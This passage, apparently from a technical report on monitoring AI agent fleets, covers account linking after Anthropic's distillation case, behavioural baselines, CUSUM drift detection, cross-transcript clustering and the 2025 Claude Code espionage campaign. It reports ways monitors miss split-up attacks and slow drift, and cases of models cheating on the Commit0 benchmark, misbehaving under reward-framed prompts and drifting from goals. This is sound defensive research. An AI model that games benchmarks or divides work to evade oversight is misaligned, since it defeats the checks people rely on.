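The largest public case of account linking comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Their purpose was distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbade these campaigns.

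If the 16 million exchanges were spread evenly, each account would have had fewer than 700, which a busy customer could produce alone. Many of the prompts were also unremarkable. Anthropic gave the example of a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic cites |
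|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, identical patterns, coordinated timing; request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's product plans |

These fields resemble those in the worked example, but Anthropic does not say how it weighted them. It also correlated network addresses, and in some cases other companies had observed the same actors on their own platforms.

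One proxy network, a service that resells access to AI models, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A monitor could correctly link those accounts to the reseller but would be wrong to attribute all their traffic to one laboratory. It therefore has to record the account holder separately from the person behind each request.

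In the February report, Anthropic describes its own detection of competitors' activity and uses that account partly to argue for export controls. The report gives no error rate, but *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) quotes a later statement from Anthropic that its classifiers often ban distillation accounts within two hours, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. That rate could still mean up to 1,000 wrongful bans per million legitimate accounts, and it does not measure how often Anthropic blames the right laboratory.

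### Recognising agents by timing and style

Campaign operators can avoid shared cards and addresses, so researchers have looked for other ways to link accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested a monitor that used only the content of queries. The monitor looked for accounts whose topics deviated from normal traffic in the same direction. The test used real chat logs with 50 simulated campaign accounts added. When the monitor raised an alarm, 94–100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts.

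Content was more useful for finding the rest of a partly known campaign than for detecting a new one. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, the method recovered 96–100% of all its accounts, although the test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size and could choose the best threshold with hindsight. When campaign accounts made up 2.5% of the population or less, no detector caught many of them while keeping false alarms low.

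Khilar's later study also starts from a few known accounts and uses timing to find the others. Suppose a program has eight workers that share forty keys, and each worker waits for an answer before sending its next request. At most eight keys are busy at any moment, and when one falls idle another soon becomes active. Forty independent users would not take turns like this. Starting from 20% of a group's keys, Khilar ranked the other accounts by how well their timing fitted this pattern. Within 20 minutes, a randomly chosen member of the group ranked above a randomly chosen outsider 92–100% of the time, depending on how the software shared out the keys.

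Even at 92%, about 240 of 3,000 outsiders would rank above a typical member of the group, leaving reviewers a great deal of work. Some ways of dividing requests leave no link in the timing. A legitimate company that spreads its work over several keys also produces linked timing, so timing can show that accounts share software but not that they are doing anything wrong.

Other research identifies the type of agent. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of 14 models was driving a browser agent, using the agent's clicks, scrolls and pauses. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's sessions that the classifier finds with the share of its attributions to that model that are correct. The best-recognised model scored 0.96. Averaged over all models and tasks, the score was 0.27 after 10 events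 and 0.72 after 100. Accuracy fell almost to chance when the classifier was trained on one kind of agent software and tested on another, but training on both kinds restored most of it.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, added details of network connections and web requests. They distinguished six agent products, human visitors and ordinary web crawlers with 100% accuracy on a website built for the purpose. The test was small and controlled, and real websites receive agents that no one has catalogued. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that their classifier often had difficulty recognising when a model was new to it.

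These fingerprints have limited use inside a fleet. Suppose two runs of the same model share a fingerprint 95% of the time. On a website where 14 models are equally common and easy to tell apart, unrelated visitors would share one about 7% of the time, so a match would add 3.7 points under Fellegi–Sunter weighting. In a fleet of copies, unrelated runs also match 95% of the time, so a match adds nothing. A mismatch is more useful there, because it may mean that another agent is using a stolen credential.

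### Identifiers issued in advance

Operators who run their own agents can avoid much of this guesswork by issuing identifiers before the work begins. Chan and colleagues proposed attaching an identifier to an agent's important outputs, such as an extra line in each request to an outside service. The identifier could point to an agent card that describes the underlying system, the particular instance with its goals and permissions, and the people or companies responsible for it. Model and tool providers would keep activity logs, which an investigator could match using the identifier. Service providers might refuse requests without an identifier, although an agent could get around this by using a website as a human would.

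Existing standards cover parts of the scheme. SPIFFE, a system for identifying software processes, checks properties of a process, such as its program image, before issuing it a short-lived certificate. It can tell workloads apart even when they run the same agent. OAuth, the usual standard for delegating access online, has an extension that names both the user and the agent acting for them. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes standard fields for an agent's type, model, provider and unique instance.

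Delegation through several agents remains difficult to verify. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service verify the chain back to the user when, for example, the user authorises agent A, which delegates to B, which delegates to C. A valid certificate also doesn't show what the process will do next, since malicious text on a web page can take over an agent while its credentials remain valid.

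The American standards institute NIST is still at an early stage of its work on agent identity. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public which metadata an agent's identity needs and how to make its logs tamper-proof. It left agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 responses, but in November the demonstration project was still only planned.

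### Activity spread over several providers

A campaign may use one company's model to plan, another's to write code and a third company's servers to run it. Each company then holds only part of the evidence, under its own account names. Otsuka and colleagues describe matching logs across organisations as an unsolved problem, since no standard ensures that the logs even use compatible formats.

Chan and colleagues point out that the American futures regulator, which has dealt with a similar problem, collects identifying information on large traders so that it can combine their positions across accounts and brokers. AI companies have so far relied on looser cooperation, such as the technical indicators that Anthropic shares with other laboratories and cloud providers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) concludes from 91 tasks that when nothing links an attacker's identities,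 even an ideal defender could not block most attacks without also refusing many legitimate users, unless new identities and repeated attempts were costly.

### Wrong merges and wrong splits

A wrong merge treats two actors as one, which can hide a change in either. Suppose one agent normally opens 10 files an hour and another opens 1,000. If the first suddenly opens 100, its activity has risen tenfold, but the merged total has risen by only 9%. A wrong merge can also cast suspicion on innocent accounts. If an analyst links one innocent account to a campaign, and the system has already grouped that account with nine others, all ten may be attributed to the campaign. Analysts can guard against this by requiring a new account to match several members of a group before they add it.

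A wrong split treats one actor as several. Each name may then have only one odd event, with no trend for a monitor to detect. The split also weakens pooled scores, because each sum leaves out part of the campaign.

The right balance depends on what the operator will do with the link. Binette and Steorts describe a rule from 1968 that chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. If banning an innocent account is 100 times as bad as leaving a guilty one alone, the operator should ban only when the probability of a match exceeds 99%. The 21% probability that accounts A and B match is far too low for a ban, but it could justify having a reviewer read their transcripts together if the operator accepts the loss of privacy. Operators can support both uses by storing each link and its weight separately from the event records, so that an analyst can undo a wrong merge without losing the original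 evidence.

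## Normal behaviour and slow departures from it

Once operators have linked event records to an entity, they can check whether it is behaving as usual. In *Application of multi-level fusion for pattern of life analysis*, Gross, Little and colleagues (2015) note that people and vehicles usually, but not always, move with a recognisable regularity. AI agents that do the same job every day are also fairly regular, so a baseline can show when one changes. But the change may be harmless, and an agent that has misbehaved since its first day may never show a change.

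### Building a baseline

The operator starts by choosing features, which are quantities it can compute from the event records of one run or one day.

| Feature | How to measure it | A departure that might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Tools called | Share of calls that go to each tool | A test-writing agent starts sending email |
| Order | How often one kind of step follows another | An upload comes straight after the agent reads a password file |
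| Variety | Number of different commands in a run | An agent that only edits and tests tries dozens of network commands |
| Resources touched | Files, accounts and systems | A coding agent opens the payroll database |
| Timing | Active hours, gaps between calls | Work continues after the user's task has ended |
| Volume and cost | Calls, data sent, money spent | Ten times the usual amount of data leaves the network |

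Microsoft sells a simple version of this monitoring. Its Entra ID Protection service learns each agent's normal activity, then flags access to unfamiliar resources, spikes in sign-ins and failed attempts to reach things the agent has no permission to use. None of these checks works in real time. A baseline doesn't require the agent's instructions or reasoning. *TraceAegis* (2025) builds its profiles from the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, all of which an operator can log at a network gateway.

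The simplest anomaly score is the number of standard deviations between a new value and the baseline average. If an agent normally makes 50 network requests a day with a standard deviation of 10, a day with 80 requests scores 3. The score is often unreliable for raw counts, because a few sessions are far larger than the rest. In SyFI's *TraceLab*, a University of Washington study of coding sessions, the median number of tool calls per session was 23, the mean was 92, and the busiest 1% of sessions had more than about 1,260. Taking logarithms of the counts helps, and so does ranking each session against past ones.

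Features also move together, and the Mahalanobis distance allows for this:

$$d = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the list of feature values for a run, $\mu$ is the list of their averages, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Suppose the number of tool calls and cost have a correlation of 0.9. A run that is two standard deviations high on both has a distance of only 2.1, because runs with more calls normally cost more. A run that is two standard deviations high on calls and two low on cost has a distance of 8.9, although each value on its own is no more unusual than in the first run.

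To score the order of steps, the operator has to sort them into a manageable number of kinds. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that groups millions of steps into clusters, so an analyst can count how often one kind follows another and look for odd sequences. One measure of oddness is surprise, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability of a step given the one before it. If an agent runs the tests after 90% of its edits, running them after the next edit has a surprise of 0.15 bits, while a step that follows the previous one only once in a thousand times has a surprise of about 10 bits.

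Averaging over a run can hide a single strange step. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) first represented each run by the average of its steps' embeddings (lists of numbers that capture the meaning of a text). Standard anomaly detectors using these averages had an F1 score below 0.70. A model trained to judge whether a run matched its task scored about 0.82, but it still ignored the order of the steps.

The operator also has to decide what to compare an agent with. Comparing it with its own past can mislead if its tasks have changed. *Four Takeaways from 413K Agent Traces* found that failing runs were longer and contained more commands than successful ones. The failures came disproportionately from hard tasks, which produce long runs whether or not the agent succeeds. Comparing runs of the same task keeps the operator from treating heavy activity as a sign of failure when it reflects a hard task.

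Normal behaviour also depends on the agent's set-up. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) studied 143,209 coding runs and found that systems with almost equal success rates worked in reproducibly different ways, and that changing the model, the agent software or the effort setting changed the workflow. The best baseline therefore covers one configuration doing one kind of task. For a new agent, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends repeating the same scenario many times before deployment and using the spread of results as the normal range.

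### Experiments on agent runs

The most encouraging result comes from the abstract of a conference talk by Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software. It describes 656 runs with three sizes of Anthropic's Claude models, in which a monitor compared the number, order and variety of each agent's tool calls with a baseline of clean runs. On well-defined tasks, every run the monitor flagged was misbehaving (100% precision). On vague tasks the signal was unreliable, presumably because there are many legitimate ways to do them. About 30% of the misaligned runs also looked normal and could be detected only by comparing the agents' outputs.

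High precision in a test of this size doesn't guarantee few false alarms in a large fleet. Even if all 656 runs had been harmless and none had raised an alarm, the true false positive rate could still have been as high as 0.46% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). In the hypothetical fleet that produces 100,000 transcripts a week, that would be roughly 450 false alarms a week. Only prompts that framed the task around a reward reliably made the agents misbehave, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of misbehaviour.

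Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, got much worse results from the metadata of tool calls, such as tool names and response lengths, than from their content. The main test used 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered what the agent sent to its tools, what it got back, or both. Zavrak measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. A neural network using only metadata reached 0.64. The same kind of network reached 0.92 using content, and a simpler method based on decision trees reached 0.975 using the same content.

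The two results are compatible. Most of the attacks in Zavrak's data changed a file path or a returned value but not the sequence of tools, so there was little to detect in the session's pattern of activity. These attacks resemble the 30% of runs that Datadog could catch only by comparing outputs. When an attacker altered only the inputs, even the network that processed the content caught just 37% of sessions.

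Zavrak also found a flaw that could affect many tests of this kind. When the same tasks appeared in the training and test data, the metadata detector's AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.90, because it had learned which tools went with which task. This knowledge is useful for monitoring a fleet that repeats a fixed set of tasks, but it doesn't help with a task the monitor has never seen. The content result is also in some doubt, because every attacked session came from one model and the normal sessions came from eight, so the detector may have partly learned that model's style. The detectors also trained on labelled attacks, which an operator looking for unknown misbehaviour would not have.

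Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained monitors on healthy runs only. The main monitor works in three steps:

1. A small neural network predicts the next step of a run from the steps so far, using the agent's text, its uncertainty about each token, and metadata such as the tool called and the time taken.
2. The monitor measures how far the actual step differs from the prediction.
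3. It adds up these differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, which Dubey set so that about 5% of healthy runs would exceed it.

The study covered 2,823 runs, and Dubey had deliberately introduced the fault in most of the failed ones. Depending on the dataset, the monitor caught 48–100% of agents stuck in loops and 17–100% of cascading tool errors. It caught 66–86% of abrupt changes of goal on four of the five datasets that contained them. It caught at most 20% of the runs in which a tool returned the wrong document. An agent that trusts a wrong document carries on much as usual, so its behaviour shows little sign of the problem.

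These were mostly faults, and a deliberate saboteur might behave differently. The monitor also did poorly on faults that arose naturally. Thirty runs produced 11 such failures, and in seven of them the agent stopped without finishing. The monitor caught one of the three runs with invented figures, and it ranked the failed runs no higher than healthy ones. Even with a baseline rebuilt from runs with the same settings, it raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs.

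On another set of runs, two simple checks did better than the monitor. One recalculated the agent's totals from the data it had received, and the other confirmed that it had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and flagged 17% of healthy runs. When an operator can define correct work precisely, checking for it directly is better than looking for unusual behaviour. Baselines are more useful where nobody can write the check in advance.

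Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, looked for this sort of unforeseen misbehaviour by comparing groups of agents. Their tool summarises every action in general terms, places similar actions near each other on a map, and measures where one group's actions are denser than the others':

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} \hat f_{g'}(p)$$

Here $\hat f_g(p)$ is the density of group $g$'s actions at point $p$, and $K$ is the number of groups. A person then reads examples from the places where the difference is largest.

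Zhong and colleagues used this method to find that MiniMax-M2.5 had been cheating on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from a project. The model searched the project's history, found the original code and copied it. After the benchmark's maintainers closed the loophole, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models each lost more than 12 percentage points. In a similar case on another benchmark, a language-model judge classified one such search as routine until the researchers gave it more context.

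Reviewers who followed the tool's ranking reached the first confirmed case within about four actions on average in all three tests, 6 to 23 times sooner than with random sampling. In the test with the largest gain, they needed an average of 62 actions instead of 4 when actions were ranked by their density within the group rather than by comparing groups. The method depends on having a comparison group that behaves better. Zhong and colleagues also point out that many differences are legitimate differences in strategy, so a person still has to judge them.

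### Adding up small departures

An agent whose behaviour changes only slightly may never have a day that looks unusual. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method for detecting such changes, called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Factories still use it to detect when a machine is going out of adjustment. Dubey's monitor uses a version of CUSUM to add up prediction errors.

Let $x_t$ be an agent's score on day $t$, in standard deviations above its baseline. The CUSUM keeps a running total:

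$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Each day, the operator adds the day's score to a running total, subtracts a small allowance $k$, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. The operator investigates when the total exceeds a limit $h$. With $k = 0.25$, daily scores of 0.9, −0.6, 1.2 and 0.6 give totals of 0.65, 0, 0.95 and 1.30. During normal behaviour, the allowance keeps bringing the total back towards zero, but after a lasting increase in the scores larger than $k$, the total tends to climb.

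*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explains that the best allowance for detecting a shift of size $\delta$ is $k = \delta/2$. With this choice, the CUSUM detects the shift sooner on average than any other method with the same time between false alarms. This is because the log-likelihood ratio for a normally distributed score $x$ is $\delta(x - \delta/2)$, so the CUSUM adds up the evidence that a shift has occurred and starts again whenever the evidence favours normal behaviour.

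Suppose an agent begins to copy slightly more data than its tasks require, which raises its daily score by 0.5. If the operator uses $k = 0.25$ and $h = 8$, the total then grows by an average of 0.25 a day and takes an average of 29 days to reach 8. This is shorter than the roughly 32 days that dividing 8 by 0.25 gives, because the reset stops the total from falling below zero on quiet days. The table compares the CUSUM with an alarm that responds to any single day above 3.0. Both give one false alarm about every 737 days. The CUSUM figures are average times published by the statistical software company SAS.

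| Lasting shift in the daily score | CUSUM: average days to alarm | One-day threshold: average days to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 737 | 737 |
| 0.25 | 84 | 334 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 160 |
| 1 | 11 | 44 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

The CUSUM detects small shifts much faster but very large ones more slowly. Bourazas notes that practitioners often run both. When the CUSUM raises an alarm, the day after its total was last zero is a good estimate of when the change began, so investigators can start reading the transcripts from that day.

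One false alarm in two years sounds negligible, but a fleet of 1,000 such agents would produce between nine and ten a week. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund shows what it costs to reduce them:

$$\text{average days between false alarms} \approx \frac{e^{2k(h+1.166)} - 2k(h+1.166) - 1}{2k^2}$$

Replacing $k$ with $k - \delta$ gives the average time to detection. Allowing only one false alarm a month across the whole fleet means raising each agent's average interval between false alarms to 30,000 days. This requires $h = 15.3$, which doubles the average detection time to 58 days. A one-day threshold with the same false alarm rate would take more than 11 years to detect the change.

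These figures apply when the operator knows the baseline exactly. An average estimated from 30 normal days has a standard error of 0.18 standard deviations. If the estimate is too low by that amount, false alarms come every 133 days instead of every 737. If it is too high by the same amount, detection takes 58 days instead of 29.

They also assume that each day's score is independent of the day before, which is unlikely when a task lasts all week. In an example from Bourazas with different settings, a correlation of 0.5 between successive scores cut the time between false alarms from 200 days to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each score from the previous one and apply the CUSUM to the prediction errors. This restores the false alarm rate, but the predictions absorb part of the shift. In the worked example, the same correlation would raise the detection time to about 67 days.

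Agents also work at very different speeds. Many monitoring systems use averages that give older observations less weight, for example by halving an observation's weight every hour. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) warns that these averages fail when agents act much faster or slower than the designer expected. One agent might take thousands of actions in an hour while another takes none. The CUSUM avoids this problem because it subtracts its allowance once per observation. However, its delay is then measured in observations, so the operator has to convert it into days.

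### What spoils a baseline

When an agent switches to a new version of its model, its whole history can become a poor guide to its behaviour. In Dubey's study, a monitor trained on runs of one model and then used on another had an AUROC of 0.527, little better than guessing, and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After Dubey rebuilt the baseline on the second model, the AUROC rose to 0.885.

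Operators who rent models from another company may not know when a model changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sent hourly test requests to 189 model services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Two of the providers declined to give details. A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

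*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its model changes and letting it return only after the operator has built a new baseline. This would disrupt a company whose provider updates its models often. It is also risky, because the new baseline will include any misbehaviour by the new version. Comparing the old and new versions on the same tasks first, as Hodoscope compares models, would give the operator a chance to notice the misbehaviour.

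New work causes false alarms too. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several harmless reasons for a model's outputs to change, including different users, different prompts and updated reference documents. The operator can adjust the monitor to allow for planned changes, but each exception also makes it somewhat easier for a misbehaving agent to go unnoticed.

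Short-lived agents have the opposite problem, which is that they have almost no history. An operator can compare them with the baseline for their configuration, but a run may still end before enough evidence accumulates. Dubey's network-based monitor detected far more failures than a simpler monitor without memory when at least nine steps remained after the fault began, but only slightly more when three or fewer remained. In an external collection of failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the fault.

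Comparing agents with their own past does not reveal misbehaviour that was present from the start. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran simulated towns of ten agents for 15 days and counted thefts, assaults and arson, all of which the rules prohibited. In the town run by Gemini 3 Flash, crimes accumulated at a nearly constant rate. A monitor that used the first week as its baseline would have treated that rate as normal and raised no alarm in the second week. In a town with a mixture of models, the total number of crimes rose quickly and then levelled off, so the same monitor would have recorded an improvement. Comparing the towns with each other did reveal the problem, because the one run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 recorded no crimes.

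Monitors that continuously update their baselines can miss gradual misbehaviour. Many systems update this way to keep up with harmless changes. If each day's score moves the baseline one-thirtieth of the way towards it, and the agent's behaviour drifts upward by 0.002 standard deviations a day, the score stays only 0.06 standard deviations above the baseline on average, well below the CUSUM's allowance of 0.25. After 500 days, the agent's behaviour has moved a full standard deviation from where it started. Also comparing the agent with a fixed reference period would reveal this change, but it would reveal harmless drift too.

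Comparing an agent with the others does not reveal a change across the whole fleet, because all the agents have changed together. Using both comparisons narrows down the possibilities.

| | Differs from agents on the same task | Resembles agents on the same task |
|---|---|---|
| **Differs from its own past** | Something changed for this agent: new instructions, a hijacking, or new misbehaviour | Something changed for everyone: a model update, a shared instruction, or misbehaviour that has spread |
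| **Resembles its own past** | A long-standing difference: an unusual role, or misbehaviour from the start | Normal work, or misbehaviour that the whole fleet has always shared |

Neither comparison can detect the case in the bottom right. To detect it, the operator needs a standard from outside the fleet, such as a written rule, a different model or a person's judgement of what the agents should be doing.

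### Evidence on slow misbehaviour

There is very little direct evidence on slow misbehaviour by real agents. No study in this section measured how long a monitor took to detect deployed agents deliberately misbehaving over weeks. The figure of 29 days in the worked example is therefore a calculation under favourable assumptions, and nobody knows how close a real fleet would come to it.

Most published figures on how soon agents drift come from simulations. *Agent Drift* (2026) gives a median of 73 interactions before drift becomes detectable. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites another simulation in which behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, and cautions that this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The two simulations use different definitions, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but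 an operator can't use either to predict how soon a real agent will drift.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 56 of 695 agent failures as behaviour that drifted over repeated interaction. In one, a Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks while customers persuaded it, one request after another, to cut prices and give away stock. It eventually set prices to zero and went broke. A daily record of its prices would have shown the trend, but this agent wasn't trying to hide anything.

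Researchers have produced similar changes on purpose. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) reproduces in full 24 ordinary-looking exchanges with OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps notes between sessions. The user's requests gradually led the agent to act first and ask for confirmation less often, and it saved these habits as defaults for later work. A monitor could watch the notes file for such changes, which may be easier than detecting their effects in the agent's actions.

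Other experiments have tested whether agents keep to an assigned goal. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that drift depended more on agents imitating the pattern of their earlier actions than on the length of the record. In a stock-trading simulation, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models mostly kept to their goal under pressure, but often abandoned it when they took over the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. If agents in a fleet hand work to one another, drift could spread this way and shift the baseline for the whole fleet.

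In Dubey's tests, the monitors caught most abrupt changes of goal, but every monitor that measured how surprising each step was missed the slow ones. Only a measure of how consistent a run was with itself detected them, and only weakly. The surprise-based monitors probably failed because each step of a slow drift is easy to predict from the steps just before it, so the CUSUM has almost no surprise to add up. A monitor that measured each day's distance from a fixed starting point might do better, but Dubey's runs, which lasted a number of steps rather than weeks, were too short to test this.

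## Reading related transcripts together

Baselines and pooled scores reduce each transcript to a few numbers and leave out most of its content. Suppose a reviewer opens ten of the forty transcripts from the customer-list example side by side. One agent read customers 1 to 250, another read 251 to 500, a third read 501 to 750, and no two ranges overlap. No single transcript shows this pattern and a suspicion score would not record it, but someone comparing the transcripts would probably notice. In cross-transcript review, a language model or a person using software makes this kind of comparison.

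It is difficult to decide which transcripts to compare. A fleet that produces 100,000 transcripts a week has about five billion possible pairs, and a language model can read only a few long transcripts at once. Some transcripts can be linked by shared credentials or files, but transcripts from the same campaign may share neither. Several systems therefore group transcripts by topic, and then a model or a person judges each group.

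### Clustering after the fact

Anthropic built one of the first of these systems to study how people use its Claude models. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. A model extracts facets of each conversation, such as its topic or the task the user wanted done. Software computes simpler facets directly, such as the number of turns.
2. The system turns one facet into an embedding and groups similar embeddings with an algorithm called k-means. The algorithm starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
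3. A model reads a sample of conversations from each cluster and writes a title and summary.
4. The system arranges thousands of clusters under a few dozen broad headings.
5. Analysts explore the result as a map or a tree, which they can colour by another facet, such as the score from a safety classifier.

In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Agent transcripts are usually much longer than chats, so a fleet operator would pay more per transcript.

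Anthropic also uses Clio to find abuse. For this purpose, Clio runs with fewer privacy safeguards, so that authorised staff can trace a cluster to the accounts behind it. In one case, many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found that they were coordinated, and removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to produce sexually explicit role-play. Simple text matching would have missed several of these efforts because they expressed the same meaning in different words.

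No per-transcript monitor could have caught the misconduct in the keyword case, because the violation was the coordination itself. But Tamkin and colleagues report only what Clio found, so its recall is unknown. They also warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, that k-means handles rare topics poorly, and that finding no misuse does not prove there was none. If a theft were split across forty transcripts, they could easily go unnoticed in a large cluster about spreadsheets.

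Clio analyzes activity across many users. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a companion system that usually analyzes one user at a time. A model first summarizes each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together and writes a report on the user's overall activity, with a harm grade and references to the interactions that support it. A request to click a button on a website could be part of a software test or of a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and the difference may be visible only in the overall pattern of activity.

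Anthropic staff compared summaries with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the conduct was harmful. The system also flagged attempts to buy components for explosives, though its instructions had not mentioned them. Apart from activity by known testers, the most harmful behaviour it had found was a limited amount of advertising spam.

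Summaries can still lose important details. If forty summaries all read "retrieved part of the customer list", a reviewer couldn't see that the parts fit together exactly. A monitoring system would do better to keep the exact file names, ranges and destinations.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Both of Anthropic's systems existed before the best-known real case of a divided attack. In mid-September 2025, the company detected an operation that used Claude Code, its coding agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, with people approving the main steps.

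The operators kept the overall plan outside Claude and gave its agents smaller tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. They also claimed to work for security firms carrying out defensive tests. Anthropic writes that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Investigators then spent ten days determining the operation's extent, banning accounts as they found them.

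Brown and colleagues describe this investigation as combining evidence from separate sessions. In its own description, Anthropic does not explain how investigators linked the sessions, or whether the first alarm came from one account or several. "Sustained" might mean an unusual volume of requests. Claude was often handling several a second, so a simple count could have revealed that volume.

The case is good evidence that a campaign can get past existing safeguards for a time, but we can learn less from it about how to detect one. The operators disguised the campaign by dividing the work and by claiming to be doing security testing, and that cover story could have misled even someone who read every transcript. The ten-day investigation also shows the disadvantage of assembling the evidence late. Anthropic has since said it is working on new ways to detect distributed attacks.

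### A monitor that works while agents run

To stop a divided attack, a monitor has to compare transcripts before it allows the next request. In the monitor of Brown and colleagues, each new request goes through these steps:

1. A per-transcript monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives it a suspicion score $s_t$ between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into a list of numbers, $e_t$.
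3. The system compares $e_t$ with the centre $c_j$ of every existing cluster and picks the most similar:

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \langle e_t, c_j \rangle$$

4. If the similarity is below a set level, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the nearest one, whose centre shifts slightly towards it.
5. The cluster stores the text and its score, leaving out duplicates.
6. The system calls a second model if the new request looks suspicious but not enough to refuse outright, or if the cluster has accumulated enough evidence. For the second test, the $k$ highest scores in the cluster must add up to more than a threshold, and at least $k$ earlier entries must each exceed a minimum.
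7. The second model reads the current request with the most suspicious stored entries, most of which may come from other accounts, and decides whether to allow it.

Suppose $k$ is 3, the threshold is 1.5 and the minimum is 0.4. Four requests from different accounts, with scores of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.45, fall into one cluster. The highest three scores add up to 1.65, so the second model reviews the group. A monitor that refuses only requests scoring above 0.9 would have allowed all four. If a thousand harmless requests with scores of 0.1 join the same cluster, the highest three still add up to 1.65.

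Brown and colleagues divide the cost of handling one request into three parts:

$$\text{cost} = C_{\text{score}} + O(dM + M \log M) + q\,C_{\text{review}}$$

The first part is the computation for the per-transcript score, which stays the same however much traffic the system has stored. The second covers comparing the $d$-dimensional embedding with $M$ cluster centres and sorting the results. In the last part, $C_{\text{review}}$ is the computation the second model uses, and $q$ is 1 if the request goes to that model and 0 otherwise.

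With a million stored transcripts, 5,000 clusters and embeddings of 1,000 numbers, comparing a request with every transcript would take a billion multiplications. Comparing it with only the cluster centres takes five million, and the sorting adds little. Reclustering from scratch would take on the order of $10^{15}$. If one request in a hundred goes to a second model that uses 20 times as much compute as scoring a transcript, these reviews add 20% to the compute used for scoring. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, about 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay.

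The similarity required to join a cluster has to suit the traffic. If the requirement is too strict, the system splits a campaign among several clusters and none reaches the threshold. If it is too loose, unrelated work joins the cluster and takes up space in the buffer that the reviewer reads. Account linking has the same two problems, wrong splits and wrong merges, but with accounts instead of topics.

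### How much the stored evidence helped

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on cybersecurity exercises in which several agents, working under separate accounts, each handled part of a forbidden task. They mixed these transcripts with 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones from public records of coding agents and web assistants. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with new harmless transcripts. The comparison monitor used the same model, gpt-4.1-mini, but read one transcript at a time.

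A monitor counted as catching a campaign if it refused at least one harmful request. The false positive rate was the share of harmless conversations with at least one refusal.

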